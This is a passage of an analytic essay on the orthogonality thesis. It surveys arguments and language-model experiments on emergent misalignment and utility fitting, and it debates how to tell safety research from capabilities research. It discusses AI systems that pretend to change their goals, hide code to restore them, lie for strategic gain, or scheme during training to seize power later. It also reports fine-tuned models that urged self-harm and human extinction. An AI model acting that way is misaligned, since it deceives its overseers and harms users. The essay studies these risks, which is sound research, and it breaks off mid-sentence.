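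Three conditions are likely to hold in most cases like this: the agent expects that adopting a new goal would serve its old one better, it cares how other agents will treat it, and those agents can at least partly see what its goal is.

The new goal need not be nicer. Suppose two agents must agree how to split $100 or both get nothing. An agent that visibly hated receiving less than $80 might get $80, though two such agents would get nothing from each other. Honesty can also be a disadvantage. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows it is strong goes away, one who knows it is weak destroys it, and one who is unsure only raids the fields. If the AI cannot lie, even its silence reveals that the castle is weak. Suppose the AI gets 10 if the attacker goes away, 7 if the fields are raided, and 0 if the castle is destroyed. It then gets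 5 on average if it is known to be incapable of lying, and 7 if it is known to be capable of it.

None of this applies to an AI far more powerful than everyone around it, because it doesn't need their trust. Even an AI with powerful rivals would usually do better by pretending to change its goal, if it could get away with it. Rivals would know this, so they would look for evidence that is hard to fake. They might also worry that the AI had hidden a virus near its code to restore the old goal later.

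The payment argument compares a contractor who makes paperclips for money with a machine that wants only paperclips. If others can see an agent's goals, they might welcome the contractor and attack the machine, and the contractor could then make more paperclips. This doesn't refute the strong form, because the machine can still plan as well as the contractor, but the strong form is a poor guide to how the machine would fare among others who distrust it.

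A series of goal changes that each make sense at the time can also end badly by the standard of the original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine that a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and that each adopts the goal of making both. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt the same preferences. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips. It could have guarded against this by making its new goal forbid any later change that would be worse for paperclips, but its allies would then have had less reason to trust it.

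## Whether training and competition favour some goals over others

Even if the likelihood claim is true and we can infer little about a system's goals from its intelligence, those goals could still usually be good. Similarly, we can't infer where a car is going from its top speed, yet most cars end up where their drivers want to go. People could build a car to drive itself into lakes, but hardly anyone would want one. The AI policy researcher Ben Garfinkel has made a similar comparison, pointing out that cars could in principle have almost any goal. To know whether AI systems' goals will usually be good, we need to know how real systems get them.

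### From possible to probable

The forum post that polled readers about the meaning of the orthogonality thesis accuses some of the thesis's defenders of a "motte-and-bailey" argument. It says they claim that a highly intelligent AI will almost certainly have goals incompatible with human life, then retreat when challenged to the safer claim that it could have such goals.

This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Bostrom's own paper, where he claims only logical possibility and says that his two theses point to "some potential dangers". But he also mentions "the independence of intelligence and final goals implied by the orthogonality thesis", which a reader could easily take to mean that intelligence and final goals are statistically unrelated.

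The charge has more force against a passage in Yudkowsky's reply to the economist Bryan Caplan. Yudkowsky listed the orthogonality thesis, instrumental convergence and the possibility of rapid gains in capability, and concluded that AI "by default does things we regard as harmful". Those premises show that AI could do harm, but the claim that it does so by default also requires a view about which goals are likely. In his defence, he immediately added that there were further reasons the problem might be hard to solve. The post also quotes the philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote that the AI in the best-known scenario would "almost certainly" have different aims from humanity's. This is a claim about probability, but MacAskill doesn't derive it from the orthogonality thesis in the quoted passage.

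Tarsney argues more cautiously that if agents with most possible final goals tend to seek power, and training can't guarantee which goal a new system has, then before releasing it we shouldn't be *extremely* confident that it won't seek power. This is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that power-seeking is likely.

### Land and the selection argument

The philosopher Nick Land thinks intelligence favours one goal, more intelligence. He starts from convergent instrumental goals, such as self-preservation and getting resources, which he calls Omohundro drives after the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He claims that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage quoted by *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post that disagrees with him. Land thinks nature has only ever produced final goals by exaggerating instrumental ones. Parental love, for example, may have begun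 as a way of getting genes into the next generation.

Even if Land is right about where final goals come from, this doesn't show that they all still serve intelligence. A goal that began as a means can stop serving its original purpose, as when people love adopted children or use birth control.

Land also changes the story of Gandhi's pill. In his version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he couldn't foresee. Land thinks refusing it means putting some other authority above thought. But Gandhi could think the matter through and reasonably decide the risk was too great.

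*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published in April 2026 under the name lumpenspace, turns Land's view into an argument about competition. According to the essay, a paperclip maximizer has three disadvantages against machines that value intelligence for its own sake. It has to keep translating between its latest physics and its original concept of a paperclip, keep treating paperclips as its final goal after learning that the goal was an accident of training, and refuse changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. The essay predicts that the machines that value intelligence will tend to win, though it doesn't expect them to be kind to people.

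Even a small burden could matter if it compounds. Suppose a machine that values intelligence and a paperclip maximizer start with equal resources, and the first gains 1 percent on the second every round. After *n* rounds, the first has 1.01<sup>n</sup> times as much as the second.

| Rounds | Resources of the intelligence-seeker for each unit the paperclip maximizer has |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 |
| 100 | 2.7 |
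| 500 | 145 |
| 1,000 | about 21,000 |

This result does not hold if the paperclip maximizer has no rivals. It may grow more slowly than another machine would have, but it still has all the resources. A big head start would also help. If it began with a million times its rival's resources, the rival would need almost 1,400 rounds to catch up, and the paperclip maximizer could use that time to destroy it. The result also depends on the burden recurring. If working out what counts as a paperclip under a new theory uses up 1 percent of the machine's resources only once, it stays about 1 percent behind and the gap never compounds.

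Lumpenspace accepts that a single dominant machine is the most serious objection, but argues that such a machine would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for threats and control its own descendants. However, a paperclip maximizer would have good reason to do all of this for the sake of paperclips. In the comments, lumpenspace compares the dominant machine to the British Empire, which was inventive at its height and then stagnated and broke up. But competition would return only if the machine's descendants came to differ from it and passed on their differences. The machine may be able to prevent this by copying itself exactly and checking the copies, which an empire can't do with its governors.

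Even among rivals, the most intelligent one may not win, because thinking uses time and energy. One commenter pointed out that ants are enormously successful. Another imagined "locusts", space probes just intelligent enough to copy themselves and consume whatever energy they find. Lumpenspace replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. Humans show that intelligence can gain far more resources than it uses. But competition favours whatever spreads best, and more intelligence helps only while it gains more than it uses.

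Two machines that both had the goal of becoming more intelligent might still do very different things with the universe. One critic of the essay observed that there are endless kinds of mathematics to learn and endless ways for a mind to grow.

### What the selection argument is an objection to

Commenters also replied that the orthogonality thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design from scratch, not about which minds competition would produce. One of them called it "trivially false" that every goal is equally likely to come out of a competition, and said that even the strong form doesn't claim this. That is a good defence of the weak and strong forms, but not of the likelihood claim. Another participant answered that people often bring up the thesis to dismiss the idea that an AI might adopt some complex, interesting goal. This repeats the motte-and-bailey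 charge, and the participant didn't give a specific example.

Lumpenspace lists five findings that would count against the essay's view:

- More capable models keep the literal goals they got from training, even through major changes of ontology.
- Machines that modify themselves protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general pursuit of more options.
- In complex environments, agents that pursue intelligence regularly lose to agents with narrow, rigid goals.
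- Reflection doesn't usually unsettle narrow goals in people or AIs.
- One machine locks in a narrow goal before competition has had any effect.

Humans are mixed evidence on the fourth point. We still like sugar, but the essay suggests that a primitive urge to explore the next valley has grown into a project to map the whole universe. Unlike the others, the fifth finding wouldn't show that the argument was wrong in the long run, only that it was much less comforting. By the time anyone observed it, it might be too late to act.

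### Values that evolved and values learned from text

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Francis Heylighen also starts from selection but makes a quite different prediction about AI. He argues that living things have values because they must keep themselves alive. An animal's sense of taste, for example, substitutes for natural selection by making the animal spit out bitter berries, which may be poisonous, before they can kill it. Such values also direct an animal's attention to what matters. Without some filter like this, there would be far too many possibilities to think through. A chess player with 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns would have about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences to consider.

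This account of evolved values doesn't apply directly to trained systems, and Heylighen doesn't claim that it does. A language model doesn't have to find food or repair itself, and people select AI systems for being useful. He therefore expects AI to flatter its users rather than compete with them for power. Heylighen imagines customers choosing a product, whereas Lumpenspace imagines machines competing with each other for resources and so expects the winners to pursue intelligence. Heylighen's picture is closer to how companies develop AI now, but it would fit less well if AI agents began earning their own money and copying themselves.

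Heylighen thinks that language models pick up human values from human writing. A model asked to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly condemn the killing, and a model asked to design a paperclip factory won't propose using people as raw material. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to these models, because they learn knowledge and values together from the same text.

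This is a good reason to expect a model that imitates people to start with roughly human preferences. But human writing also includes murder mysteries and extremist pamphlets, and a model learns to continue those too. Later training may also reward a model for completing a task regardless of how it does so. Heylighen himself warns that the harder developers push a system to maximise one measure, the more likely it is to find loopholes.

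He also argues that a machine devoted to a single goal would be overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. But chess programs pursue only winning, and they beat every human player without examining anything like 10<sup>88</sup> sequences, because they are good at judging which moves are worth examining. This shows that an agent can have an excellent sense of what is relevant without caring about people, though it doesn't prove that a paperclip maximizer would cope with the real world, which is far less predictable than a chessboard.

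Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a 2025 book about AI risk, draw a third conclusion from evolution. According to the critical essay *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they argue by analogy with natural selection that AIs trained by anything like today's methods will have preferences very different from ours. The critics complain that this is more an extended metaphor than a testable theory. If evolution can suggest machines that seek intelligence, machines that flatter us and machines with alien preferences, we can't use the analogy to predict which to expect without details of how training works.

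### Counting arguments

Some people think we can say bad goals are likely without knowing those details. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, has pointed out that the goals we would want are a tiny part of an enormous space, and asked "why should we believe we will hit the target?" *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of this reasoning. If we draw from a collection with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

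Joe Carlsmith (2023) examines an argument of this kind in *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a model that behaves well in training in order to gain power later. A very wide range of long-term goals could give a model a reason to scheme, whereas a model that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. Other things being equal, we might therefore expect training to produce a schemer. Carlsmith takes this argument seriously but has doubts, because training may actively work against schemers and scheming still strikes him as "a fairly specific and conjunctive story", meaning that it requires many separate things to be true.

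Belrose and Pope (2024) argue against this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that the same argument would prove that neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, can't learn to add. Suppose we train a network on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of ways to answer the sums it wasn't trained on has more than 430 million digits. Nearly all of these ways are wrong, so the argument implies that the network will memorise its 992 answers and fail on all other sums, but real networks do learn to answer new sums.

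Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fail in this way, scoring almost perfectly on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. In one experiment, ordinary training passed close to many bad solutions like these but still arrived at a network that got 98.5 percent of new examples right.

Belrose and Pope argue that the case for expecting scheming relies on a faulty assumption, that all possibilities are equally likely unless we have a reason to think otherwise. Under this assumption, the probability of an event depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a 50 percent chance. Belrose and Pope see little other reason to expect scheming, and put the chance that it would emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

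The chance of getting a good goal depends heavily on whether all goals are assumed to be equally likely. In an invented example with 1,000 bad goals and one good one, the chance of getting the good one is about 0.1 percent if all are equally likely. If training makes the good goal 10,000 times as likely as any particular bad one, the chance is 10,000 / 11,000, or about 91 percent.

Defenders of counting arguments reply that they never meant every goal to count equally. Many more settings of a network's parameters produce a simple rule than a complicated one, so if we count settings rather than rules, we should expect networks to learn addition. One defender adds that every reasonable way he knows of weighting goals still puts most of the weight on bad ones. That may be true, but his conclusion then depends on the weighting, and he would have to explain why training so often gives developers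 what they want in other areas. Chatbots, for example, follow instructions in languages that didn't appear in their instruction training. Another commenter answers that networks generalise well today only because researchers spent years finding out how to make them do so, and that nobody has yet done the same for scheming.

Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a "true" goal hidden behind its behaviour. They think it is a mistake to ask whether a frog that snaps at flies is really after flies or small black dots, since flies are usually the only such dots in a pond and evolution only had to produce frogs that got fed. But the difference would matter if someone threw black pellets. People who worry about scheming ask what an AI would do in an equally unfamiliar situation, such as having the chance to take power. Belrose and Pope accept that it is an open question which learned patterns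 would control an AI's behaviour in new situations.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that training systems on a wider range of situations leaves them less room to learn the wrong goal, and that no known example of a wrongly learned goal comes close to the kind of error that would lead to catastrophe. The paper adds that any current language model could explain why the goals in these examples were mistakes, but a model can know what its designers wanted without wanting it. The argument about variety is stronger, because there is an example of it working. In one video game, an agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and moving the coin in a few percent of the training games was enough to correct it.

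That remedy worked because the agent's behaviour revealed its goal as soon as the coin moved. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argues that a capable schemer would give the right answers in training whatever its final goal was. Although more examples can rule out a wrong theory of addition, they can't rule out a goal that always leads to the right answer while anyone is checking. The commenter grants that this applies only to systems that can already deceive and plan far ahead, which the agent in the video game could not do.

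## What experiments on language models show about goals and capability

Researchers can't yet test a superintelligence, but they can ask language models of different sizes thousands of questions, or retrain one model in several ways, and see whether its preferences change along with its skill. These experiments measure a disposition to answer in a certain way, which may or may not come from a goal. For example, a chatbot might give bad advice about cars. If its final goal were to make cars break down, it would also order the wrong parts if it could, and it would give good advice to a driver who was sure to do the opposite. A chatbot that only had a habit of giving bad advice would have no reason to do either. Few of the experiments so far could distinguish between these two chatbots.

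### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked whether the preferences that language models express are consistent with each other. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and had 23 models choose between two at a time by answering A or B. They usually asked each question ten times. They also put the options in both orders, because some models tend to pick a particular letter when they have no clear preference.

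They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and adjusted these numbers until they matched the model's choices as closely as possible under the following rule:

P(x is chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. If a kayak and a horse had the same average utility, the model should choose each 50 percent of the time. If the kayak had an average utility of 1 and the horse had 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84 percent of the time. If a model chose haphazardly, no set of utilities would predict its answers to new questions well.

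The predictions were better for more capable models, with capability measured by MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Circular preferences, like those of the man who kept paying to swap his drinks, appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the triples sampled from the largest models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60 percent of the time. This is roughly what we would expect from Taylor's argument about consistency. However, these results concern the form of the models' preferences, and a consistent model could still prefer almost anything.

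### Rewording and context

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after long extracts from programming work. They were testing a common criticism of such studies, that a model's preferences change when someone rewords the question.

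The criticism is stronger when it concerns the task a model is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models compare 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. Each model made 122,500 choices. The broad ranking was similar across contexts, with an average correlation of 0.96, and saving a life, for example, stayed above receiving money. But on average 60.8 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically differed by a factor of about 2.5 between contexts. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing a death for six of seven world regions, but it did so for none of them when it had no task.

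It is unclear whether the model's own preferences changed in these cases. A model writing a Reddit post may instead be predicting what a Reddit user would say, as a novelist does with a character, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate the two explanations. Either way, a utility function fitted in one context is a poor predictor of the fine details of the model's choices in another.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tried a different test on newer models. If a model prefers a treatment that eases a disease to a free holiday, it should also prefer a treatment that cures the disease. They took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, then compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A model passed on a given comparison if it never became less likely to choose the outcome as the outcome improved. Across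 16 model set-ups the average pass rate was 59.5 percent, and size was a poor guide to it within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family:

| Model | Pass rate without reasoning first | Pass rate with reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

A single tiny dip is enough to fail the test. A version of GLM-4.5 that had only been pretrained passed just 10.1 percent of the time, although its choices closely followed the intended order overall. A model can also pass by ignoring the improvements altogether. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1 percent, but its choices hardly changed from the worst version of an outcome to the best. So the result doesn't refute the finding of Mazeika and colleagues, which covered many more models. Three sizes from one family are also weak evidence about scale, especially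 since developers often train small models to imitate large ones. The result does suggest that a good fit to one fixed list of outcomes overstated how coherent the models were.

### Whether capable models come to share values

The likelihood claim would be weaker if more capable models reliably ended up with the same values. Mazeika and colleagues found some convergence of this kind. They represented each model's utilities as a list of numbers and measured how similar the lists were for every pair of models. More capable models had more similar lists, even when the models came from different companies.

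Other evidence on convergence is mixed. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) also reports that models' values converge, including those of Chinese and American models, and that each model's values hardly depend on the language of the questionnaire (the lowest correlation between languages was 0.954). But as its title suggests, models that endorse the same values may not act alike. Trhlik and colleagues asked models which countries had "better vibes" or "cooler people", and found that Claude, the French model Mistral and the Chinese model Qwen all leaned towards poorer countries. An earlier audit of GPT-4o mini found a bias towards rich Western countries.

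Even if values do converge, capability may not be the reason. Large models learn from much the same text, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this explains the similarity. To find out, someone would have to compare equally capable models trained on very different text. For now, knowing that a language model is highly capable does help us guess its stated values, but that may only be because highly capable models have learned from similar text.

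The shared values also do not look like the moral truth that some critics of the orthogonality thesis hope models will discover. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would give up about ten American lives to save one Japanese life, although it may deny any such preference if asked directly. More reassuringly, larger models tended to dislike outcomes in which they gained power by force, though a few of the more capable ones were exceptions.

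### Emergent misalignment

Retraining a single model gives cleaner evidence, because most of what it knows stays the same. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on about 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code containing a security flaw the user had not asked for. Afterwards the model sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect Betley's team called emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for wiping out humanity.

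Training on flawed code was not enough to cause the change. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains that training on insecure code had no such effect when users had requested the code for a harmless educational purpose, and neither did training on secure code. The change seems to have depended on the assistant in the examples doing something bad to a person who trusted it.

The best-known figure for the effect, about 20 percent, is probably too high. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that it comes from eight questions that Betley's team chose after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. On the 48 questions the team had fixed in advance, the model gave misaligned answers only 6 percent of the time.

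Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on code was not essential. Training GPT-4o on wrong answers about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had a similar effect, which was usually larger. After learning to give bad advice about cars, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

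They then looked for what had changed inside the model, using a tool that breaks its internal activity into many features. One feature, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public parameters and traced them to web pages about villains and domination.

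This suggests that a model learns many kinds of character from human writing, and that training it on harmful answers makes the unpleasant characters more likely to appear. If so, GPT-4o's answers are better described as showing a disposition to talk like a villain, and it did not reason its way from insecure code to a plan against humanity. That disposition could still be dangerous in a model that can act, because a model that imitates a villain well enough might do what a villain would do.

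### How general the effect is

Later studies disagree about how often this happens. Schreiber and Goldstein confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 public models on insecure code, twice each. Only two of the 12 became misaligned both times, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in a model with only half a billion parameters. The choice of training data may explain most of this difference. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of code, all 12 models they trained became misaligned.

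Small details of the data can matter too. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) seemed to show that a few good examples could cure a misaligned model almost at once, but this was largely because the good and bad examples differed in length. Wang and colleagues had also reported a quick cure, after about 200 harmless examples, and it would be worth checking whether length played any part in that result. More generally, *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies of misalignment read too much into models' behaviour and need stronger evidence. It shows, for instance, that the measured rate of emergent misalignment can shift a lot when a different model grades the same answers.

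### Whether one disposition can change alone

Emergent misalignment mainly shows that a model's dispositions are connected to each other. The orthogonality thesis is about the connection between goals and intelligence, so it could still be true even if a model's bad dispositions always occurred together. But the connection between dispositions matters for predicting what real systems will be like, because a developer who sets out to change one habit may change the model's whole character.

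With some effort, researchers can train a model to misbehave on only one subject. The forum post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* describes models that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved normally. Training penalised these models for any change in their answers on other subjects. The research paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that the general change is more stable and efficient than the narrow one, so ordinary training tends to produce it first. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried different training schedules instead of a penalty. They found no strong run in which the model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better on other subjects.

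Stopping training early can also help. In five of the seven runs in which insecure code made a public model misaligned, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped after the model had learned at least 90 percent of the task but before it became misaligned. This never worked with medical advice, presumably because reckless advice to patients is already close to the kind of harm their test measured.

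These difficulties show that current training methods make some combinations of dispositions much easier to produce than others, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis.

### Whether capability changes too

How training affected the models' abilities matters more for the orthogonality thesis, and Domingues and colleagues measured this separately. They trained eight public models on each of 13 harmful datasets, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, leaving out questions on the subject of the training. They also tested the models on science, arithmetic and following instructions.

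The score for bad behaviour is the increase in the share of answers in which a model misbehaves, divided by the largest increase possible. If a model misbehaved in 20 percent of its answers before training and 60 percent afterwards, its score would be 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The table gives each model's average score over the 13 datasets. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

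| Model | Increase in bad behaviour | Change in ability (percentage points) | Change in share of coherent answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −6.7 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −1.7 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | +1.0 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | +1.3 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −5.9 | −16.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | +0.6 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
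| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | +0.2 | −0.1 |

Four of the models (Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B) became clearly worse behaved while their test scores changed by less than two points. This is slight evidence against Railton's suggestion that an AI's moral sensitivity might be hard to remove without damaging its ability to solve problems. The result also fits the weak form of the thesis, since models of about the same ability had quite different dispositions.

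The test scores make the result look clearer than it is. The same four models also gave more confused or rambling answers, which the researchers excluded when they measured bad behaviour. Ministral-3-14B, which changed most, also lost ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The training method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual design, in which case its near-perfect score is little evidence of how firmly it holds its values. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so another run might give somewhat different numbers.

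### Training a model towards a chosen aim

Armstrong argued that people could build an AI of roughly human ability with any goal that humans can understand. The closest thing to a test is to choose a goal and train a model towards it. Mazeika and colleagues did this with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B. They had a larger model play American citizens, based on census data, and vote on which outcomes they preferred, then trained the small model to give the same answers. Its agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2 to 90.6 percent on questions it had not seen.

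This is a modest change, because the model already agreed with most of the votes. The new questions also paired the same 373 outcomes used in training, where each outcome had appeared in about 55 questions on average. A model could do well by learning which outcomes the citizens liked, without adopting any broader view of what matters.

Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a more capable model for wrong answers. The model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning before answering. One version learned to write insecure code, and others learned to give bad advice about health, law or cars. In every area except health, the reward rose until it was close to the maximum. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

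So a fairly capable model can learn to do something that almost no customer would want. But the later versions also became more incoherent, so the researchers had to test earlier ones. They didn't check whether o3-mini would find new ways to give bad advice, as it would if misleading people had become its final goal. The experiment therefore supports Armstrong's claim only in his looser sense of having a goal.

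### What would have to be true of a superintelligence

The weak form is about highly intelligent agents. A badly behaved chatbot shows that a bad disposition is possible at its level of ability, but critics who expect intelligence to lead to morality can say that it isn't intelligent enough yet. No experiment on present models can rule that out. The converging values of larger models give these critics little support either. Mazeika and colleagues studied models released before 2025 and plotted the trends against scores on an exam, which are capped at 100 percent, so we can't use the trends to predict the values of a mind that would find the exam trivial.

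The likelihood claim is easier to test because it is about the systems people actually build, but the answer depends on how they build them. If models get their values mainly from human writing, a system that learned mostly by trial and error in some other environment might have quite different values, however intelligent it was.

The claim that goals stay fixed as intelligence grows is the hardest to study this way. Mazeika's team described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and asked the models to compare these futures with other outcomes. Larger models were more averse to having their strongest preferences reversed. The story of Gandhi's pill would lead us to expect this, but the researchers say it doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values. The models were choosing between two written descriptions and could not bring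 about or prevent the changes described.

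## What would count as safety research and nothing else

People who infer the separability claim from the orthogonality thesis rarely spell out the argument. In full, it would go something like this:

1. An AI's goals are independent of its intelligence.
2. Safety research works on an AI's goals, and capabilities research works on its intelligence.
3. So safety research can advance without advancing capabilities.

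### Problems with both premises

The first premise could mean that almost any pairing of goals and intelligence is possible, which is the weak form of the thesis. But the conclusion is about training real models, and a method that makes a model kinder might also make it more intelligent.

A language model's goals depend on the same parameters as its knowledge of French and chemistry, so training that changes its goals can also change what it knows. These side effects may be small. Domingues and colleagues, for example, made some models behave worse with little change in their test scores. Goals and skills may therefore be roughly independent under some kinds of training, but the evidence for this comes from experiments, not from the orthogonality thesis.

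The second premise is wrong about much safety research. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) divides the field into four areas, and only alignment is mainly about what an AI aims for. The others are robustness (withstanding attacks and unusual conditions), monitoring for hazards, and reducing wider risks, for example by improving computer security.

Work on an AI's goals can also improve its skills. An assistant that understands which parts of a letter to keep when someone says "make this shorter" is closer to doing what its user wants and is also a better editor. Hendrycks and Mazeika list "executing clear instructions" and "helpfulness" as general capabilities.

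The thesis is still a reason to do safety research, as Everitt and colleagues concluded. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite Armstrong's paper on the thesis when they argue that a knowledgeable and quick-witted agent need not be honest or kind. They conclude only that models need more than intelligence. In their view, researchers have to measure whether a given method adds what is missing without also raising capabilities.

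### The researcher's intention

Harding and Kirk-Giannini define safety research by its aim. This is a reasonable way to describe a field, but a method's effects don't depend on what its inventor intended. Pretraining, for example, makes models more accurate and versatile, but it also helps with robustness and monitoring, so work with no safety motive can improve safety.

It is also hard to be sure of anyone's intentions, including one's own. Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues in *What just happened?* (2026) that the future could go so many ways that researchers can nearly always find one in which their favourite project helps. He recalls a colleague justifying a web-browsing model on the grounds that looking things up would make it more honest. TW123, a forum user, suspects that arguments about alignment and capabilities are often really about whether the researcher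 is a good person. Knowing that may help us decide whom to trust or fund, but we can't use it to predict what the research will do.

### Aiming and ability

Another approach is to distinguish how well people can aim an AI from how much it can do. On this view, an aligned AI tries to do what its designer intended, whether or not it succeeds. In the earlier chess example, a program that tries to win but loses every game is aligned but weak, and letting it look further ahead improves only its ability.

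Some research is easy to classify. *Alignment and capabilities* lists faster chips and the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, as progress in capabilities but not in alignment. It accepts that alignment research would be a very small part of capabilities research if "capabilities" meant anything that makes an AI more useful to a customer.

Ngo argues in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that the distinction between alignment and capabilities works well for AI systems but badly for research, because a discovery can have uses that nobody expected. Physicists who studied the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth. Similarly, research on what happens inside a neural network could help people both inspect a model's reasoning and get better work from it. Ngo adds that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good, and that most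 machine learning research is neither alignment nor capabilities research because it improves performance only on narrow tasks.

An AI that reliably pursues the goals it is given may also be dangerous if the wrong person chooses them. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that people could deliberately misuse alignment methods, but it opposes stopping alignment research, partly because models without safeguards are easier for criminals to use. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats the size of this problem as an empirical question. It proposes looking for methods that make an AI takeover less likely without giving anyone fine-grained control over what an AI does. Such methods would count as safety research even though they are designed not to make AI easier to direct.

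### Worst cases and averages

Ngo suggests favouring research that tries to prevent a model's worst behaviour or to understand its thinking. Making models larger does neither, and he puts it at the capabilities end of the spectrum. He puts agent foundations, the theoretical study of ideal agents, at the other end. But he reports that MIRI kept its work on agent foundations secret because it might advance capabilities, so even his clearest example of alignment research may have that side effect. By 2026 he had given up trying to rescue the distinction between alignment and capabilities research.

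*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* also distinguishes worst-case from average-case performance. It treats this as separate from its distinction between what a system can do and what nobody can make it do. For example, a team might search for dangerous answers but report only the average result over many attacks. In a pilot survey of ten alignment papers, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none cited an independent check of its main claim. One person classified the papers, and the sample was so small that the true share reporting such results could be anywhere from 17 to 69 percent. Still, a criterion based on worst cases would probably exclude much of what people now call alignment research.

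Hendrycks and Mazeika measure reliability in "nines". If a system succeeds with probability *p*, the number of nines is

k = −log<sub>10</sub>(1 − p)

Raising a success rate from 99.9 to 99.99 percent adds only 0.09 percentage points to an average score, although it removes nine out of ten failures. This makes reliability look like a safety property that barely affects ordinary benchmark scores.

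Long tasks complicate the worst-case criterion, because removing rare failures can also make a system much more capable. Suppose an AI agent has to complete 1,000 steps, any failure ruins the whole job, and failures are independent. If each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, the agent finishes about 37 percent of jobs (0.999<sup>1000</sup>). At 99.99 percent, it finishes about 90 percent. The criterion works better for failures that seldom come up in ordinary use, such as misbehaviour that appears only when someone attacks the system or when the system predicts that nobody will notice.

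### Differential progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika accept that safety and capability often rise together, and ask how much of each a method adds. A capabilities externality is an increase in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of trying to improve safety. They compare three models, to which we can give some invented scores:

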